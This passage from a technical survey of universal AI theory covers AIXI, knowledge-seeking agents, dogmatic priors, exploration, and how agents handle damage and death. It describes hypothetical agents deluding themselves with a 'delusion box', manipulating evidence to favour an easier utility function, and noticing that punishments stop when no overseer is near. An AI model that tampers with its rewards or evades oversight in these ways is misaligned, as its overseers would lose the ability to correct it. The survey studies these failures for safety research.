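Orseau, in *Universal Knowledge-Seeking Agents* (2011), describes this agent as "halfway between Solomonoff Induction and AIXI". It plans as AIXI does but needs no teacher to supply rewards. Orseau proved that its behaviour becomes optimal in the long run for a class of horizons, but the agent works only in deterministic environments. In a random environment, it may treat noise as information and watch a detuned television forever. Orseau accepts that one could also call this self-delusion.

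Orseau, Lattimore and Hutter (2013), in *Universal Knowledge-Seeking Agents for Stochastic Environments*, changed the goal to remove this fault. Leike's thesis, *Nonparametric General Reinforcement Learning*, compares the new goal with one that also pursues noise. An entropy-seeking agent maximises the expected value of −log₂ ξ(percepts), which measures how surprising its percepts will be. The 2013 agent is information-seeking. It maximises the expected value of

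(entropy of its weights before the percepts) − (entropy of its weights after them),

where the weights are the probabilities it gives to the possible environments. Percepts count only if they change those probabilities.

For example, suppose an agent gives one environment a probability of 90% and another 10%. It can watch a screen that shows a random bit in both environments, or run a test that returns 0 in the first and 1 in the second. The screen provides 1 bit of surprise but no information about which environment is true. The test provides 0.47 bits of surprise on average, all of it information about which environment is true. The entropy-seeking agent therefore watches the screen, and the information-seeking agent runs the test. If every environment were deterministic, the two agents would agree, because all surprise would come from not knowing which environment is true.

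Orseau and his co-authors proved that the information-seeking agent learns to predict the results of actions it does not take. AIXI has no such guarantee, and later designs add information-seeking to help it explore. The information-seeking agent also avoids inescapable traps. An agent whose only goal was to predict correctly might enter such a trap on purpose, because the same percept would follow every action. As Orseau points out, a knowledge-seeking agent gives such a trap no value, since it has nothing more to learn there.

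Changing AIXI's goal does not change its forecasts, as in the two-cycle example. A knowledge-seeking agent's goal and forecasts are not separate in this way, because its utility depends on its own probabilities. On another universal machine it would start with different weights, so the same history could have a different utility. If it were certain of the true environment, its weights could never change, and every action would have an information value of 0. Ring and Orseau's informed version still has preferences because it plans with the true environment but calculates its utility from ρ. A knowledge-seeking agent can also run out of information to gain. One that starts with eight equally likely environments can gain at most 3 bits in its whole life.

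This connection means that a defect in the predictor can become a defect in the goal. *On the Computability of Solomonoff Induction and Knowledge-Seeking* (2015) shows how the probability missing from a semimeasure can cause this. In its example, an agent thinks two environments equally likely and can choose between two actions. Action α produces a percept with a probability of only 0.1, but that percept reveals which environment is the true one. Action β produces a 0 with a probability of 0.5 in both environments, so it reveals nothing. For both actions, the remaining probability goes to no percept. The entropy-seeking score counts only percepts that arrive, so α scores 0.43 and β scores 0.5. The agent chooses β, although neither environment contains noise like the television's.

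### Goals about the world

Knowledge-seeking avoids the delusion box, but Bill Hibbard objects in *Model-based Utility Functions* (2011) that it is of little use to someone who wants an agent to do anything else. He looks for a remedy that would work with many different goals, and proposes defining utility on the agent's model of the environment instead of on its percepts.

Suppose an agent is meant to keep a greenhouse at 20 degrees. If its utility depends on the thermometer reading, programming the delusion box to display 20 gives it as much utility as heating the greenhouse. Under Hibbard's proposal, the agent uses its whole history, including its commands to the box, to infer a program that describes the environment, then calculates its utility from the greenhouse temperature in that description. The program would describe a cold greenhouse with a box that displays 20, so the agent would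 gain nothing by using the box. In *Ethical Artificial Intelligence* (2014), Hibbard compares this with caring about the well-being of one's dogs, which gives an owner a reason to avoid delusions about how they are.

The agent infers its model from its history, so this kind of utility is still a function of the history, and Wyeth and Hutter's version of AIXI could use it if the utility is continuous. But removing rewards does not by itself prevent self-delusion. The goal-seeking agent has no rewards and still uses the box, because its utility depends only on observations.

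Defining utility on the state of the world isn't always enough either. *Avoiding Wireheading with Value Reinforcement Learning* (2016) points out that this state includes the delusion box's setting. The reward that comes out of the box is therefore a function of the state, and it is highest when the box always returns 1. An agent has no incentive to delude itself if its utility depends only on the inner state, which excludes the box's setting. But if it has to learn its utility function from evidence, it may still manipulate the evidence to favour a function that is easier to satisfy.

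Another objection is that the agent needs an accurate model. Hibbard's page *Wireheading, the Delusion Box and Model-Based Utility Functions* argues that an agent with a bad model would have simpler and more serious problems than wireheading. For example, someone who mistakes a pistol for a hair dryer may die trying to dry their hair.

This reply works for mistakes that the agent's percepts could reveal, but some differences between models never show up in percepts. One program might contain a warm greenhouse, and another a cold greenhouse whose thermometer always gives the same readings as the warm one's. *Reinforcement learning with imperceptible rewards* gives an example of two hypotheses that cannot be distinguished by any observation but require different policies, even though nothing the agent does is irreversible.

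Solomonoff's convergence theorem concerns forecasts of percepts, and the two greenhouse programs make the same forecasts, so the theorem doesn't help here. However much data the agent collects, the programs keep the relative weights the prior gave them, so the choice of universal machine can determine whether the agent turns on the heating. An agent whose utility depended on the thermometer reading would not have this problem, since each action would have the same value under both programs.

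## Biased priors and traps: when learning stops

AIμ has nothing to learn, and in a passive environment Solomonoff's predictor receives the next bit whatever it forecasts. AIXI, however, has to learn from data that depend on its actions. If it avoids an action, it may never find out what would have happened, and one bad choice can prevent it from learning everything it might have learned later.

### Heaven and hell

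Hutter illustrates the problem with two environments and two actions, 0 and 1. In one environment, choosing 0 in the first cycle brings a reward of 1 in every cycle, which Hutter calls heaven. Choosing 1 brings a reward of 0 in every cycle, which is hell. In the other environment, the two actions have the opposite effects. Later actions make no difference in either environment.

AIμ is given the true environment and earns m over a lifetime of m cycles. An agent without this information must choose its first action before it has any evidence, and later evidence can't help it. Whichever action it picks, it earns m in one environment and 0 in the other. Tossing a coin gives it an expected m/2 in each, which is still m/2 less than AIμ earns. So no policy can come close to AIμ's total in both environments. By contrast, a predictor that gets its first bit wrong loses only one point and still sees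 the second bit.

Hutter thought it unfair to count m lost rewards against an agent for one uninformed choice. He proposed comparing each of AIXI's actions with the one AIμ would take after the same history. All actions are equally good in hell, so the wrong first choice counts as a single error. Hutter claimed that, by this count, AIXI's share of wrong decisions would tend to zero in every environment that matters for artificial intelligence, though he said there might be strange exceptions. The claim requires AIXI to keep learning whatever it needs to compare its actions.

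### What the convergence theorem leaves out

The proof that ξ converges to μ takes one sequence of actions as given and compares the two sets of forecasts along it. The actions are "pure spectators" in this proof, so it doesn't matter who chose them or why. But an agent that uses the forecasts to choose its actions also relies on forecasts for the actions it rejects, which the theorem doesn't cover.

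Suppose action L earns a reward half the time and action R always does, but an agent that looks one cycle ahead starts out believing R has only a 40% chance of earning a reward. It chooses L and estimates L's 50% reward rate more and more precisely. If L's results carry no information about R, the agent never revises its 40% estimate and keeps choosing L.

Hutter calls an environment uniform if ξ's errors about the other actions are at most a fixed multiple of its error about the action taken. With a bounded horizon, AIXI's serious mistakes become rare in uniform environments, but Hutter concedes that some relevant environments are not uniform.

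*Nonparametric General Reinforcement Learning* extends convergence from single forecasts to values. The value of a policy is its expected future reward, weighted by the discount and here scaled to lie between 0 and 1. For any policy π, the value that ξ assigns to π approaches the true value of π, with probability 1, on the histories that π produces. AIXI therefore learns the value of its own policy, but this doesn't guarantee that it acts well, because an agent that always took the worst action would also learn the value of its policy.

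### The dogmatic prior

Leike and Hutter (2015), in *Bad Universal Priors and Notions of Optimality*, used this gap to design universal priors that make AIXI act badly. With their dogmatic prior, AIXI follows almost any rule the designer chooses.

The construction starts with an ordinary universal mixture ξ and a computable policy π, such as "always choose L". Leike and Hutter then define an environment ν. As long as the agent obeys π, ν produces percepts with the same probabilities as ξ. After the first disobedient action, it returns a reward of 0 forever. They combine the two into a new mixture,

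ξ′ = ½ν + (ε/2)ξ,

where ε is a small positive number. Since ξ gives every computable environment some weight, ξ′ does too, so it is still a universal mixture.

Scaled to sum to 1, the weights are 1/(1 + ε) for ν and ε/(1 + ε) for ξ. With ε = 0.1, they are about 0.91 and 0.09. Obedience never changes them, because ν and ξ give the same probability to every percept that an obedient agent receives. After a million obedient cycles, the agent still assigns a probability of about 0.91 to disobedience leading to hell. The table shows what it expects from its next choice, where v is the value that ξ assigns to obeying π.

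| Component | Weight | Value of obeying | Value of disobeying |
|---|---|---|---|
| ν, which punishes disobedience | 0.91 | v | 0 |
| ξ, the original mixture | 0.09 | v | At most 1 |
| ξ′, the combination | 1 | v | At most 0.09 |

If v is more than 0.1, obeying is the only optimal choice. Suppose L gives a reward of 0.2 in every cycle and R would give 1. AIμ chooses R from the start, but AIXI learns that L is worth 0.2, compares this with at most 0.09 for trying anything else, and chooses L forever. A single try of R would refute ν, because ν does not allow a reward of 1 after disobedience.

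AIXI deviates from the policy only when following it has become nearly worthless, and a smaller ε makes deviation less likely. Leike and Hutter prove that for any policy and any finite lifetime, some universal mixture makes AIXI follow that policy for its whole life.

The dogmatic prior also affects prediction tasks, in which AIXI earns 1 for each correct guess. Let π be a policy that guesses every third bit correctly and gets the others wrong. Its average reward is 1/3, well above ε, so an AIXI with a long horizon keeps following it and predicts worse than random guessing. There are therefore sequences that AIXI predicts badly if someone picks the machine to mislead it. The error bound proportional to K that Hutter hoped for could still hold for machines without such a bias, or for a horizon of one cycle. With that horizon, the threat of punishment has little effect, because later punishment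 doesn't count and following π earns almost no expected reward on a bit that π is about to get wrong.

A predictor loses very little by using ξ′. ξ′ gives any string of percepts at least a twentieth of the probability that ξ gives it, so its total logarithmic loss exceeds that of ξ by at most log₂ 20, or about 4.3 bits, however long the sequence is. The invariance theorem guarantees a constant bound of this kind for prediction, even with a bad choice of machine. The same bound applies to AIXI's predictions, but in the example with L and R, AIXI loses 0.8 of a reward in every cycle, forever.

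Rathmanner and Hutter recommended giving the predictor a large body of existing knowledge before the data. That doesn't help here either, because an obedient agent could read all of science and ν would still predict every page as well as ξ does.

Leike and Hutter hope their examples will help others recognise unnatural machines. One could require that the agent's machine and an agreed reference machine each have a short interpreter for the other. By Leike and Hutter's count, the dogmatic machine needs only 4 extra bits to run the reference machine's programs when ε is 0.1. The interpreter for the opposite direction must include π, ε and a description of the reference machine, so a simple dogma such as "always choose L" adds little to its length. In 2010, Markus Müller tried to identify natural machines by how easily universal machines simulate one another, but found that the distribution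 this method needs does not exist.

### A prior that makes every action equal

The indifference prior gives AIXI no reason to prefer one action over another. Suppose the agent has two actions, 0 and 1, and a lifetime of m cycles. Each program on Leike and Hutter's second machine consists of an m-bit key followed by an ordinary program. In each cycle, the machine reads the next bit of the key, flips the agent's action if that bit is 1, and passes the result to the ordinary program.

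All keys have the same length and so the same weight. Whatever the agent does, keys with half of the weight turn its action into a 0 and the rest turn it into a 1. Percepts may reveal earlier bits of the key, but they carry no information about the next one. Every policy therefore has the same expected reward, and AIXI's behaviour depends only on its rule for breaking ties.

This machine is unnatural because it has no programs shorter than m bits. The result also fails if we extend the agent's lifetime without changing the machine. Leike and Hutter note a similar problem for the predictor. If the shortest program for a sequence has more than m bits, the error bound allows a mistake at each of the first m steps.

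### Two tests that almost any agent can pass

Hutter proved that AIXI is Pareto optimal, meaning that no other policy does at least as well in every environment and better in at least one. He considered this a minimum requirement for an optimal agent. Leike and Hutter later showed that every policy, including one that does nothing, is Pareto optimal if the class of environments contains all computable ones.

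Suppose a rival policy does better than π in some environment. Then the two policies must choose different actions after some history. Leike and Hutter's proof builds an environment that replays the percepts of this history, then gives a reward of 1 forever (heaven) if the agent takes π's action and 0 forever (hell) if it doesn't. π does better than the rival in this environment, so the rival is not at least as good as π in every environment. The environment is computable even if π is not, because a program only has to store one finite history and one action.

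Legg and Hutter's measure of intelligence makes finer distinctions, because it gives each policy a score,

Υ(π) = Σ w(ν) · V(π, ν),

where w(ν) is the prior weight of environment ν and V(π, ν) is the value of π in it. No agent can score exactly 0 or 1, because the class includes an environment that always returns 1 and another that always returns 0. The lowest score belongs to an agent that uses AIXI's formula to minimise its reward, so scoring very badly takes as much skill as scoring very well.

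AIXI is guaranteed the highest score only on a test that weights environments by AIXI's own prior. With a suitable dogmatic prior, AIXI scores arbitrarily close to the minimum on a test that uses an ordinary prior. AIXI can also score badly with its prior unchanged if the test gives 99.9% of the weight to an environment where AIXI's first action leads to hell and any other first action leads to heaven. AIXI then scores at most 0.001, while any agent that starts differently scores at least 0.999. With another choice of weights, an agent that does nothing scores close to the maximum. Leike and Hutter conclude that AIXI is a relative theory of intelligence, which depends on the choice of universal machine.

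### Why AIXI stops exploring on every machine

The dogmatic and indifference priors need specially designed machines, but Orseau proved in 2010 that AIXI is not asymptotically optimal with any universal prior. An agent is asymptotically optimal if, in every computable environment, the gap between the value of its policy and the best value still available shrinks to zero. Like Hutter's count of wrong decisions, this standard is measured from the position the agent has already reached. An agent in hell meets it, since no policy could do better from there.

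*Nonparametric General Reinforcement Learning* gives a proof by contradiction. In an environment μ, action β earns a reward of 1/2 in each cycle, while action α starts a detour with no reward. A detour that begins in cycle t lasts so long that at most 1/t of the weight of the agent's future rewards comes after it.

Suppose AIXI kept taking detours forever. At the start of each detour, the true value of its policy would be at most 1/t, which tends to zero. By on-policy convergence, AIXI's estimate of that value would also tend to zero. But μ predicts every percept correctly, so its weight never falls below its prior weight w(μ). Choosing β forever would have value 1/2 in μ, so AIXI always has a policy that it values at w(μ)/2 or more. Since AIXI follows the policy it values most, its estimate cannot tend to zero. This contradicts the supposition, so AIXI must stop taking detours after some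 cycle.

Another environment is identical up to that cycle, but from then on α always earns a reward of 1. AIXI receives the same percepts as before, so it keeps choosing β and misses half the available reward in every cycle. Orseau calls this the "good enough effect". Every later decision AIXI makes there is wrong, so Hutter's claim holds only if such environments are among the strange exceptions he allowed for.

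Cohen, Catt and Hutter (2020) give a numerical example of the effect in *Curiosity Killed or Incapacitated the Cat and the Asymptotically Optimal Agent*. Action 0 always gives a reward of 1/2, while action 1 gives 0 before some unknown step i and 1 from then on. The agent assigns probability 1/2 to action 1 never giving a reward, and 1/(2(i + 1)(i + 2)) to each possible starting step i = 0, 1, 2, .... It discounts future rewards by a factor of 0.9 per step.

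At step 0, there is a 1/4 chance that action 1 already pays. Trying it once and then acting on the result is worth 0.25 × 1 + 0.75 × 0.9 × 0.5, or 0.5875, which is better than the 0.5 from never trying. But suppose a try at step 100 fails. The probability that action 1 never pays is then 102/103, and another try is worth at most

102/103 × 0.45 + 1/103 ≈ 0.455.

The agent stops trying action 1, so if that action starts to give reward at step 1,000, the agent never finds out. By the same calculation, one failed try at step 9 or later is enough to make it stop. With a discount of 0.99, the threshold is step 99, so an agent that looks further ahead explores for longer but still stops.

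AIXI's formula does better when every mistake is reversible, as in ergodic environments, where an agent can get from any state to any other. If the mixture contains only ergodic environments with finitely many states and the agent's horizon keeps growing, the agent becomes asymptotically optimal. This is because exploring everything takes a fixed time, which becomes a negligible part of the horizon. If the horizon is bounded, a dogmatic prior can still trap the agent in these environments.

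According to Leike's thesis, a more general theorem of Hutter's has caused confusion because it depends on which policy produced the history. If some other policy has explored enough, AIXI's mixture learns what it needs from that history, and its planner then chooses well. AIXI fails on its own histories because its planner does not take the actions that would produce the data needed to correct the mixture.

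### Making the agent explore

Later designs keep a Bayesian mixture over computable environments but change how the agent acts on it. In Thompson sampling, which William Thompson proposed in 1933 for much simpler problems, the agent draws one environment at random according to the current weights. It acts as if that environment were true for long enough to cover most of its horizon, then draws again. Under the dogmatic prior with ε = 0.1, about one draw in eleven comes from the part of the mixture without the threat, so the agent eventually disobeys and sees a result that refutes ν.

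Random draws also correct more ordinary errors. If the agent draws an environment that predicts too much reward and acts on it, that environment loses weight when the actual reward is lower. An environment that predicts too little reward loses weight when the agent draws a better one and earns more than the first one predicted.

BayesExp, which Tor Lattimore designed in 2013, combines AIXI with the information-seeking agent. It calculates how much information about the true environment it could expect to gain within its horizon. If the amount exceeds a threshold, it explores for the whole horizon. Otherwise, it takes one step as AIXI would. The threshold falls towards zero over time. Long exploration matters because a reward may come only after a long series of actions, none of which earns a reward by itself.

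Trying random actions less and less often is not enough. Suppose an agent explores at step t with probability 1/t, and some feature of the environment is visible only at steps 2, 4, 8, 16 and so on. The probabilities of exploring at these steps add up to only 1, and the agent has a 29% chance of exploring at none of them.

In *A Strongly Asymptotically Optimal Agent in General Environments*, Cohen, Catt and Hutter (2019) designed a third agent, Inq (Inquisitive Reinforcement Learner). At each step, Inq considers "expeditions" of every length m, each chosen to gain as much information as possible. It takes an expedition's next action with a probability proportional to the expected information gain, up to 1/(m²(m + 1)), which is 1/2 for a one-step expedition and 1/12 for a two-step one. Inq decides again at every step whether to continue, so it rarely completes long expeditions. If it committed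 to them in advance, its expected reward would collapse each time a long one began.

All three agents are asymptotically optimal in some sense. The table compares them with AIXI. In the table, "gap" means the best value still available minus the value of the agent's own policy.

| Agent | Gap in computable environments | Condition on the horizon |
|---|---|---|
| AIXI | Can stay at 1/2 forever | None |
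| Thompson sampling | Its expected size tends to 0 | None |
| BayesExp | Its average over time tends to 0 | Grows more slowly than the agent's age |
| Inq | Tends to 0 with probability 1 | Bounded |

Inq's guarantee depends on randomness, since Lattimore and Hutter had proved in 2011 that no deterministic policy can achieve it in all computable environments. BayesExp and Inq can afford to explore less and less because a prior with finite entropy leaves only a finite amount of information to gain. (Inq penalises complexity slightly more than AIXI does, to keep its prior's entropy finite.)

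### Exploring until something breaks

An agent can also become asymptotically optimal by falling into a trap, because the best policy available there may be easy to find, though nearly worthless. Cohen and colleagues proved in 2020 that, under one assumption about the true environment, an agent that is asymptotically optimal in every computable environment ends up either destroyed or incapacitated with probability 1.

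The assumption, called No Heaven, is that no course of action in the true environment brings nearly maximal rewards forever. Suppose the agent has recurring opportunities to carry out some computable plan but does so only n times. Another computable environment behaves like the true one until the agent carries out the plan once more, and then gives maximal rewards forever. The agent's percepts are the same in both environments, so if it were in the other one, it would keep passing up maximal rewards. An asymptotically optimal agent can't do that, so it must carry out every computable plan again and again.

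One of those plans may be dangerous. If each execution has at least a 1% chance of destroying the agent, its chance of survival falls below 1% after 459 executions and tends to zero as they continue. The agent can avoid destruction only if it loses the opportunity to destroy itself. Cohen and colleagues call an agent incapacitated if it no longer has any recognisable chance of destroying itself, since a person or an autopilot normally has that ability. They leave the definition of destruction open because the theorem applies to any event.

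This is almost the reverse of what happens under the dogmatic prior. There, AIXI follows the prescribed policy because it never tests its belief that deviating leads to hell (minimum reward forever). An asymptotically optimal agent has to keep testing whether other actions lead to heaven (maximum reward forever). Thompson sampling, BayesExp and Inq all do this, even where the No Heaven assumption fails.

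Cohen and colleagues therefore consider it reasonable for AIXI to stop exploring when it judges the risk too great. One of them wondered as a child whether he could fly if he jumped from high enough, and never found out because testing it was too dangerous.

One proposed agent, Mentee, leaves exploration to a mentor. It usually maximises expected reward under its mixture, but sometimes lets the mentor choose the action, more often when it expects to learn more from doing so. With a bounded horizon, its performance eventually matches or exceeds the mentor's, and the probability that it defers tends to zero. In a simple test environment with traps and a weak mentor, Mentee did better than both the mentor and the asymptotically optimal agents. The mentor doesn't have to be good at the task but has to avoid disasters, so Mentee's safety depends on knowledge that the universal prior doesn't supply.

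### Optimality by construction

Hutter had suggested in 2003 that one might regard AIXI as optimal by construction. He compared it with the standard Bayesian treatment of slot machines with unknown payout probabilities. Statisticians start by assuming that every probability is equally likely, then work out which sequence of plays has the highest expected total. Many call this solution optimal even though it depends on that assumption. On this view, comparing AIXI with AIμ measures how much harder it is to act without knowing the environment, and a large difference doesn't mean AIXI is flawed.

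*From AGI to ASI* restates the defence in 2026. AIXI stops exploring once it is certain enough about its environment, and the paper presents this as part of how the agent balances learning against reward.

The defence is consistent with every result above. If disobedience really had a 91% chance of leading to hell, it would be sensible to give up a possible reward of 1 for a safe 0.2. But the agent's confidence comes entirely from its prior, and its experience could never have changed it. An agent that does nothing because of a dogmatic prior is also optimal by construction in this sense.

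*From AGI to ASI* concedes that the choice of universal machine may matter in practice. It suggests training an approximate universal predictor or agent on as much data from interesting sources as possible. Such data could correct a dogmatic prior if they showed what happens after disobedient actions and the agent inferred that its own disobedience would have the same results. Records of obedient behaviour would not change the probability of the threat.

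## Damage, death and the agent's place in its world

In Hutter's "hell" environment, AIXI can no longer earn reward, but it still receives percepts and chooses actions. A real machine can also break, and AIXI's definition has no obvious way to represent this.

### A player outside the game

In *Formalizing Embeddedness Failures in Universal Artificial Intelligence*, Wyeth and Hutter state the assumption behind this gap, which is that AIXI's policy is fixed and nothing in the environment can overwrite it. They compare AIXI to a video game player who watches the screen and presses buttons but doesn't believe the game is computing the player's thoughts.

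Both parts of AIXI depend on this assumption. The programs in the mixture ξ only read actions and return percepts, and the agent calculates on a private tape that no environment can write on. The planner takes a maximum over the agent's actions in every future cycle, so it calculates values as if the agent will keep choosing the best action up to its horizon. The informed agent AIμ plans the same way.

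AIXI can still predict some of the effects of damage. Suppose a fall makes a robot's computer choose its movements at random. No program in ξ represents this as damage to the agent's reasoning, but one of them reads each action and carries out a random one instead, so it predicts the percepts the damage would produce.

Ring and Orseau dropped the assumption that the environment cannot rewrite the agent's program. In a later model of theirs, the agent is just a collection of bits on the environment's tape. Wyeth and Hutter doubt that this later model is a useful theory of intelligence, because it assumes so little.

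### The anvil

The wiki entry *Anvil Problem* reports Yudkowsky's claim that AIXI, or a computable version of it, would eventually let an anvil fall on itself "just to see what happens". Bensinger's *The Problem with AIXI* (2014) defends the claim in a dialogue with an imaginary supporter of AIXI.

The main argument is about program length. Suppose AIXI has spent its life in a laboratory and is now holding an anvil over its own computer. One program predicts that the laboratory percepts will continue after the anvil falls. A second program predicts the same percepts up to the impact and nothing afterwards, so it needs an extra rule that no past percept supports. If that rule takes 20 bits, the second program has about a millionth of the first one's weight. Earlier punishments and dark screens provide little evidence for the second program, because all of them ended.

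The supporter proposes several repairs, and *The Problem with AIXI* answers each of them:

| Proposed repair | Bensinger's answer |
|---|---|
| Lower the reward whenever AIXI approaches a danger | AIXI learns what its teachers punish, and may notice that the punishments stop when nobody is near the button |
| Teach it to expect one enormous punishment | The fear must outweigh any reward AIXI might hope to find at the bottom of a cliff, so it could dominate everything AIXI does |
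| Treat the end of the horizon as death | The designer sets the horizon in advance, but an accident can happen sooner |
| Delete programs that predict good rewards after signs of death | Someone would have to list every series of camera images that could come before destruction |
| Start AIXI's life in a simulated hell, so that it fears going back | Either the fear spreads to harmless actions, or AIXI tests it and finds it false |
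| Add a "death" symbol, or programs that halt | Programs without the extra rule fit the past equally well and are shorter |

Bensinger thinks these repairs don't address the underlying problem. People who see others die conclude that they could die too, because they consider themselves similar. AIXI is uncomputable, so no program in its mixture describes an agent like itself. If it saw an identical agent destroyed, it would have no direct way to infer that it could be destroyed too.

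Bensinger would therefore replace Solomonoff's programs with descriptions of whole worlds, plus "bridge hypotheses" about which physical processes in a world produce the agent's experiences. An agent could revise these hypotheses as it gathers evidence, whereas AIXI always identifies its percepts with a program's output. Bensinger admits the proposal is still informal and could have worse flaws.

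### What the two sides establish

Bensinger also published comments from three anonymous AIXI researchers. One objected that the criticism confuses Solomonoff induction with AIXI, because the guarantees it discusses are for sequence prediction while the agent it discusses is AIXI. The predictor's error bound does carry over to AIXI, but only for the actions AIXI takes, so it does not guarantee that AIXI will know what a dropped anvil does before it drops one.

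The specialist added that any learning agent, including a human, can lack this knowledge. The specialist also saw no real difference between receiving no more percepts and receiving a constant percept, such as "black", with the worst possible reward. ξ contains programs that return such a percept forever after the anvil falls. It also contains programs in which damage changes the effects of the agent's actions, as long as the change is computable.

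This reply shows that AIXI can represent the consequences of its destruction, but not that it gives them enough weight. Suppose AIXI expects a reward of 0.6 per cycle if it puts the anvil down. If it drops the anvil on itself, it expects 0.65 per cycle if its percepts don't turn black, and 0 if they do. AIXI puts the anvil down only if it assigns the black outcome a probability above 7.7%, so a probability of one in a million is far too low to make it do so.

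Bensinger's argument doesn't show that AIXI would drop the anvil either. If AIXI expected 0.6 from surviving in both cases, even a one-in-a-million chance of blackness would make it put the anvil down. AIXI's formula gives no bonus for curiosity, so "just to see what happens" is a reason to drop the anvil only if the result could lead to more reward.

Experience could also raise the probability of blackness. A commenter on Bensinger's post imagined AIXI running on several machines in different places that share their data. Each time one breaks, AIXI loses its view of that place and its ability to act there. A short rule that covers all these losses would also predict what happens when the last machine breaks. Bensinger conceded to another commenter that the criticism would be "very wrong" if AIXI could start without a concept of death and eventually form one.

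In *Responses to all criticisms of AIXI*, Wyeth suggests another source of evidence. Engineers could harmlessly tamper with the agent's hardware so that it sometimes takes a different action from the one AIXI would choose. Ordinary AIXI would carry on as if someone else had briefly chosen its actions. A slightly modified AIXI would work out what it should have done at each step and attribute any difference to the environment. After learning which physical events change its actions, it could infer that an anvil falling on its hardware would change them permanently. Wyeth expects small modifications like this to AIXI to be enough for practical approximations, but has not proved it.

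AIμ avoids the anvil if the environment it knows returns a reward of 0 forever after the impact and another course of action has a higher expected reward. In this simple case, planning from outside the environment causes no mistakes, and any mistake AIXI makes comes from the weights in its mixture. Nobody has calculated those weights, and they depend on the choice of universal machine.

### Missing probability as death

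Wyeth also points out in *Responses to all criticisms of AIXI* that Bensinger's discussion of halting overlooks programs that run forever but stop producing percepts. These programs are already in ξ without any special symbol for death, and they are the reason ξ's probabilities can add up to less than 1.

Martin, Everitt and Hutter (2016), in *Death and Suicide in Universal Artificial Intelligence*, interpret this missing probability as the agent's estimate of its chance of dying. AIXI chooses each action from a history that ends with a percept, so if no percept arrives, it can't act again. The probability of death after an action is therefore

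1 − (sum of the probabilities of all possible next percepts).

A policy provably has the same value under this definition as in an environment where death is followed forever by a special percept with a reward of 0. Death gets the value 0 because the value formula adds up the rewards in percepts and a missing percept adds nothing, not because anyone chose that value.

Missing probability is harmless in a prediction task. In the toy mixture from the first section, suppose we add the 6-bit program that prints 11 and then nothing more. After 11, the mixture assigns a probability of 74% to a 1 and 17% to a 0, with 9% missing. The best guess is 1 however we interpret the missing 9%, since adding all of it to 0 would give only 26%. More generally, the missing share is the same whichever bit a predictor guesses, but for an agent it can differ from one action to another.

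Suppose a robot at the top of a cliff can stay and receive a reward of 0.6 in every cycle, or jump and receive no more percepts. The table gives the value of each action per cycle, first with rewards between 0 and 1 and then with 1 subtracted from every reward.

| Action | Rewards from 0 to 1 | Rewards from −1 to 0 |
|---|---|---|
| Stay | 0.6 | −0.4 |
| Jump, with no further percepts | 0 | 0 |
| Jump, with the lowest reward forever | 0 | −1 |

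AIμ stays when the rewards lie between 0 and 1. After the shift it jumps, because the value of receiving no percepts is still 0. Martin and colleagues prove more generally that AIμ avoids certain immediate death if rewards are never negative and some action has a positive value, and seeks it if all rewards are negative.

Shifting the rewards has no such effect in the last row, where the environment always returns a percept. Leike and Hutter (2015) note in *On the Computability of AIXI* that multiplying all rewards by a positive number and adding a constant doesn't change the best policy if the environment's probabilities add up to 1. In the cliff example, multiplying still doesn't change the robot's choice, but adding a constant can. If we subtract 0.5 from every reward, staying is worth 0.1 and the robot stays, but it would jump if the value of staying later fell below 0.5 on the original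 scale.

The reversal requires an environment that can stop returning percepts and a planner that assigns missing percepts a value of 0. It doesn't come from learning, since AIμ starts with an exact model of what each action does.

The agent's choice can also depend on how the planner adds up rewards. Hutter's one-line formula for AIXI counts only histories that last until the final cycle, so a history that ends early contributes nothing, not even the rewards already collected. Suppose two cycles remain. One action earns 1 and then ends the history, while the other earns 0.4 in each cycle. Under the one-line formula, the actions are worth 0 and 0.8, so the agent picks the second. If each reward is counted as it arrives, they are worth 1 and 0.8, and the agent picks the first. Leike and Hutter recommend counting rewards as they arrive because an ordinary computer can then approximate a nearly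 optimal AIXI with an infinite horizon. Martin and colleagues also count rewards this way.

Martin and colleagues tentatively suggest using negative rewards as a safety device. An agent that preferred death might destroy itself once it became capable enough, before it became dangerous to people. They add that a suicidal agent would pose its own risks, and that giving it a safe way to destroy itself would be hard. The agent would also have to believe that destroying its hardware would end its percepts. If it instead expected destruction to bring the lowest reward forever, it would try to survive.

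### What survival teaches the agent

AIXI has to estimate the chance of death, but it can only learn from histories in which it is still alive. Suppose it initially considers two environments equally likely. They return the same percepts, but one has a 10% chance of ending in each cycle and the other never ends. Every cycle AIXI survives multiplies the weight of the risky environment by 0.9 relative to the safe one.

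| Cycles survived | Probability of the risky environment | Estimated chance of death in the next cycle |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 50% | 5% |
| 10 | 26% | 2.6% |
| 20 | 11% | 1.1% |
| 50 | 0.5% | 0.05% |

If the risky environment is the true one, the chance of death is still 10% after 50 cycles. AIμ plans with this probability, but AIXI may now take the risk for a small extra reward. Martin and colleagues prove that a risky environment's weight never rises relative to that of its safe counterpart. Only the agent's death could be evidence for the risky environment, and the agent can't learn from that.

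They also prove that AIXI's estimated chance of death tends to zero along the sequence of actions it takes, in both safe and risky computable environments. This limit matters little if the actual risk stays at 10% per cycle, because the agent is then certain to die eventually. The table shows how far its estimate can fall before the agent dies.

This overconfidence comes from the predictor. A universal predictor given a sequence that could stop at any moment would also assign a rising probability to the sequence continuing, even if no one used its forecasts to plan.

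AIXI may still believe that other actions would kill it. If it always stays away from the cliff, its survival is no evidence that jumping is safe. Martin and colleagues write that AIXI learns that it will "live forever, but not necessarily that it is immortal". Under the dogmatic prior, AIXI likewise never tests the threat of hell, but its untested belief about the cliff may be true and keep it alive.

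### Missing probability as ignorance

Wyeth writes in *AIXI with general utility functions* that nobody has sufficiently justified reading the missing probability as death. A program can stop producing output after any easily described history, even if nothing in that history threatens the agent. AIXI could also expect its body to be destroyed and still expect to see a black screen afterwards.

In *Value Under Ignorance in Universal Artificial Intelligence*, Wyeth and Hutter propose treating the missing probability as ignorance. On this view, a program that stops producing output makes no further predictions, but the world may go on. The agent then has a set of probability distributions, each dividing the missing probability differently among the possible continuations. Wyeth and Hutter study an agent that judges each policy by its lowest expected utility over this set. They calculate this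 value with the Choquet integral, which extends expected value to non-additive probabilities.

At the cliff, jumping leaves all of the probability missing, so this agent values it at the lowest possible reward, which is 0 on the original scale and −1 after the shift (last row of the cliff table). The agent stays in both cases, because subtracting a constant from every reward lowers the value of every policy by the same amount.

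This agent isn't always more cautious than one that reads the missing probability as death. In one of Wyeth and Hutter's examples, action 1 always earns a reward of 1. Action 2 earns 2, but each time there is a 50% chance that no percept arrives and the history ends. The reward in cycle t has a weight of 2^(−t), so always choosing action 1 is worth 1.

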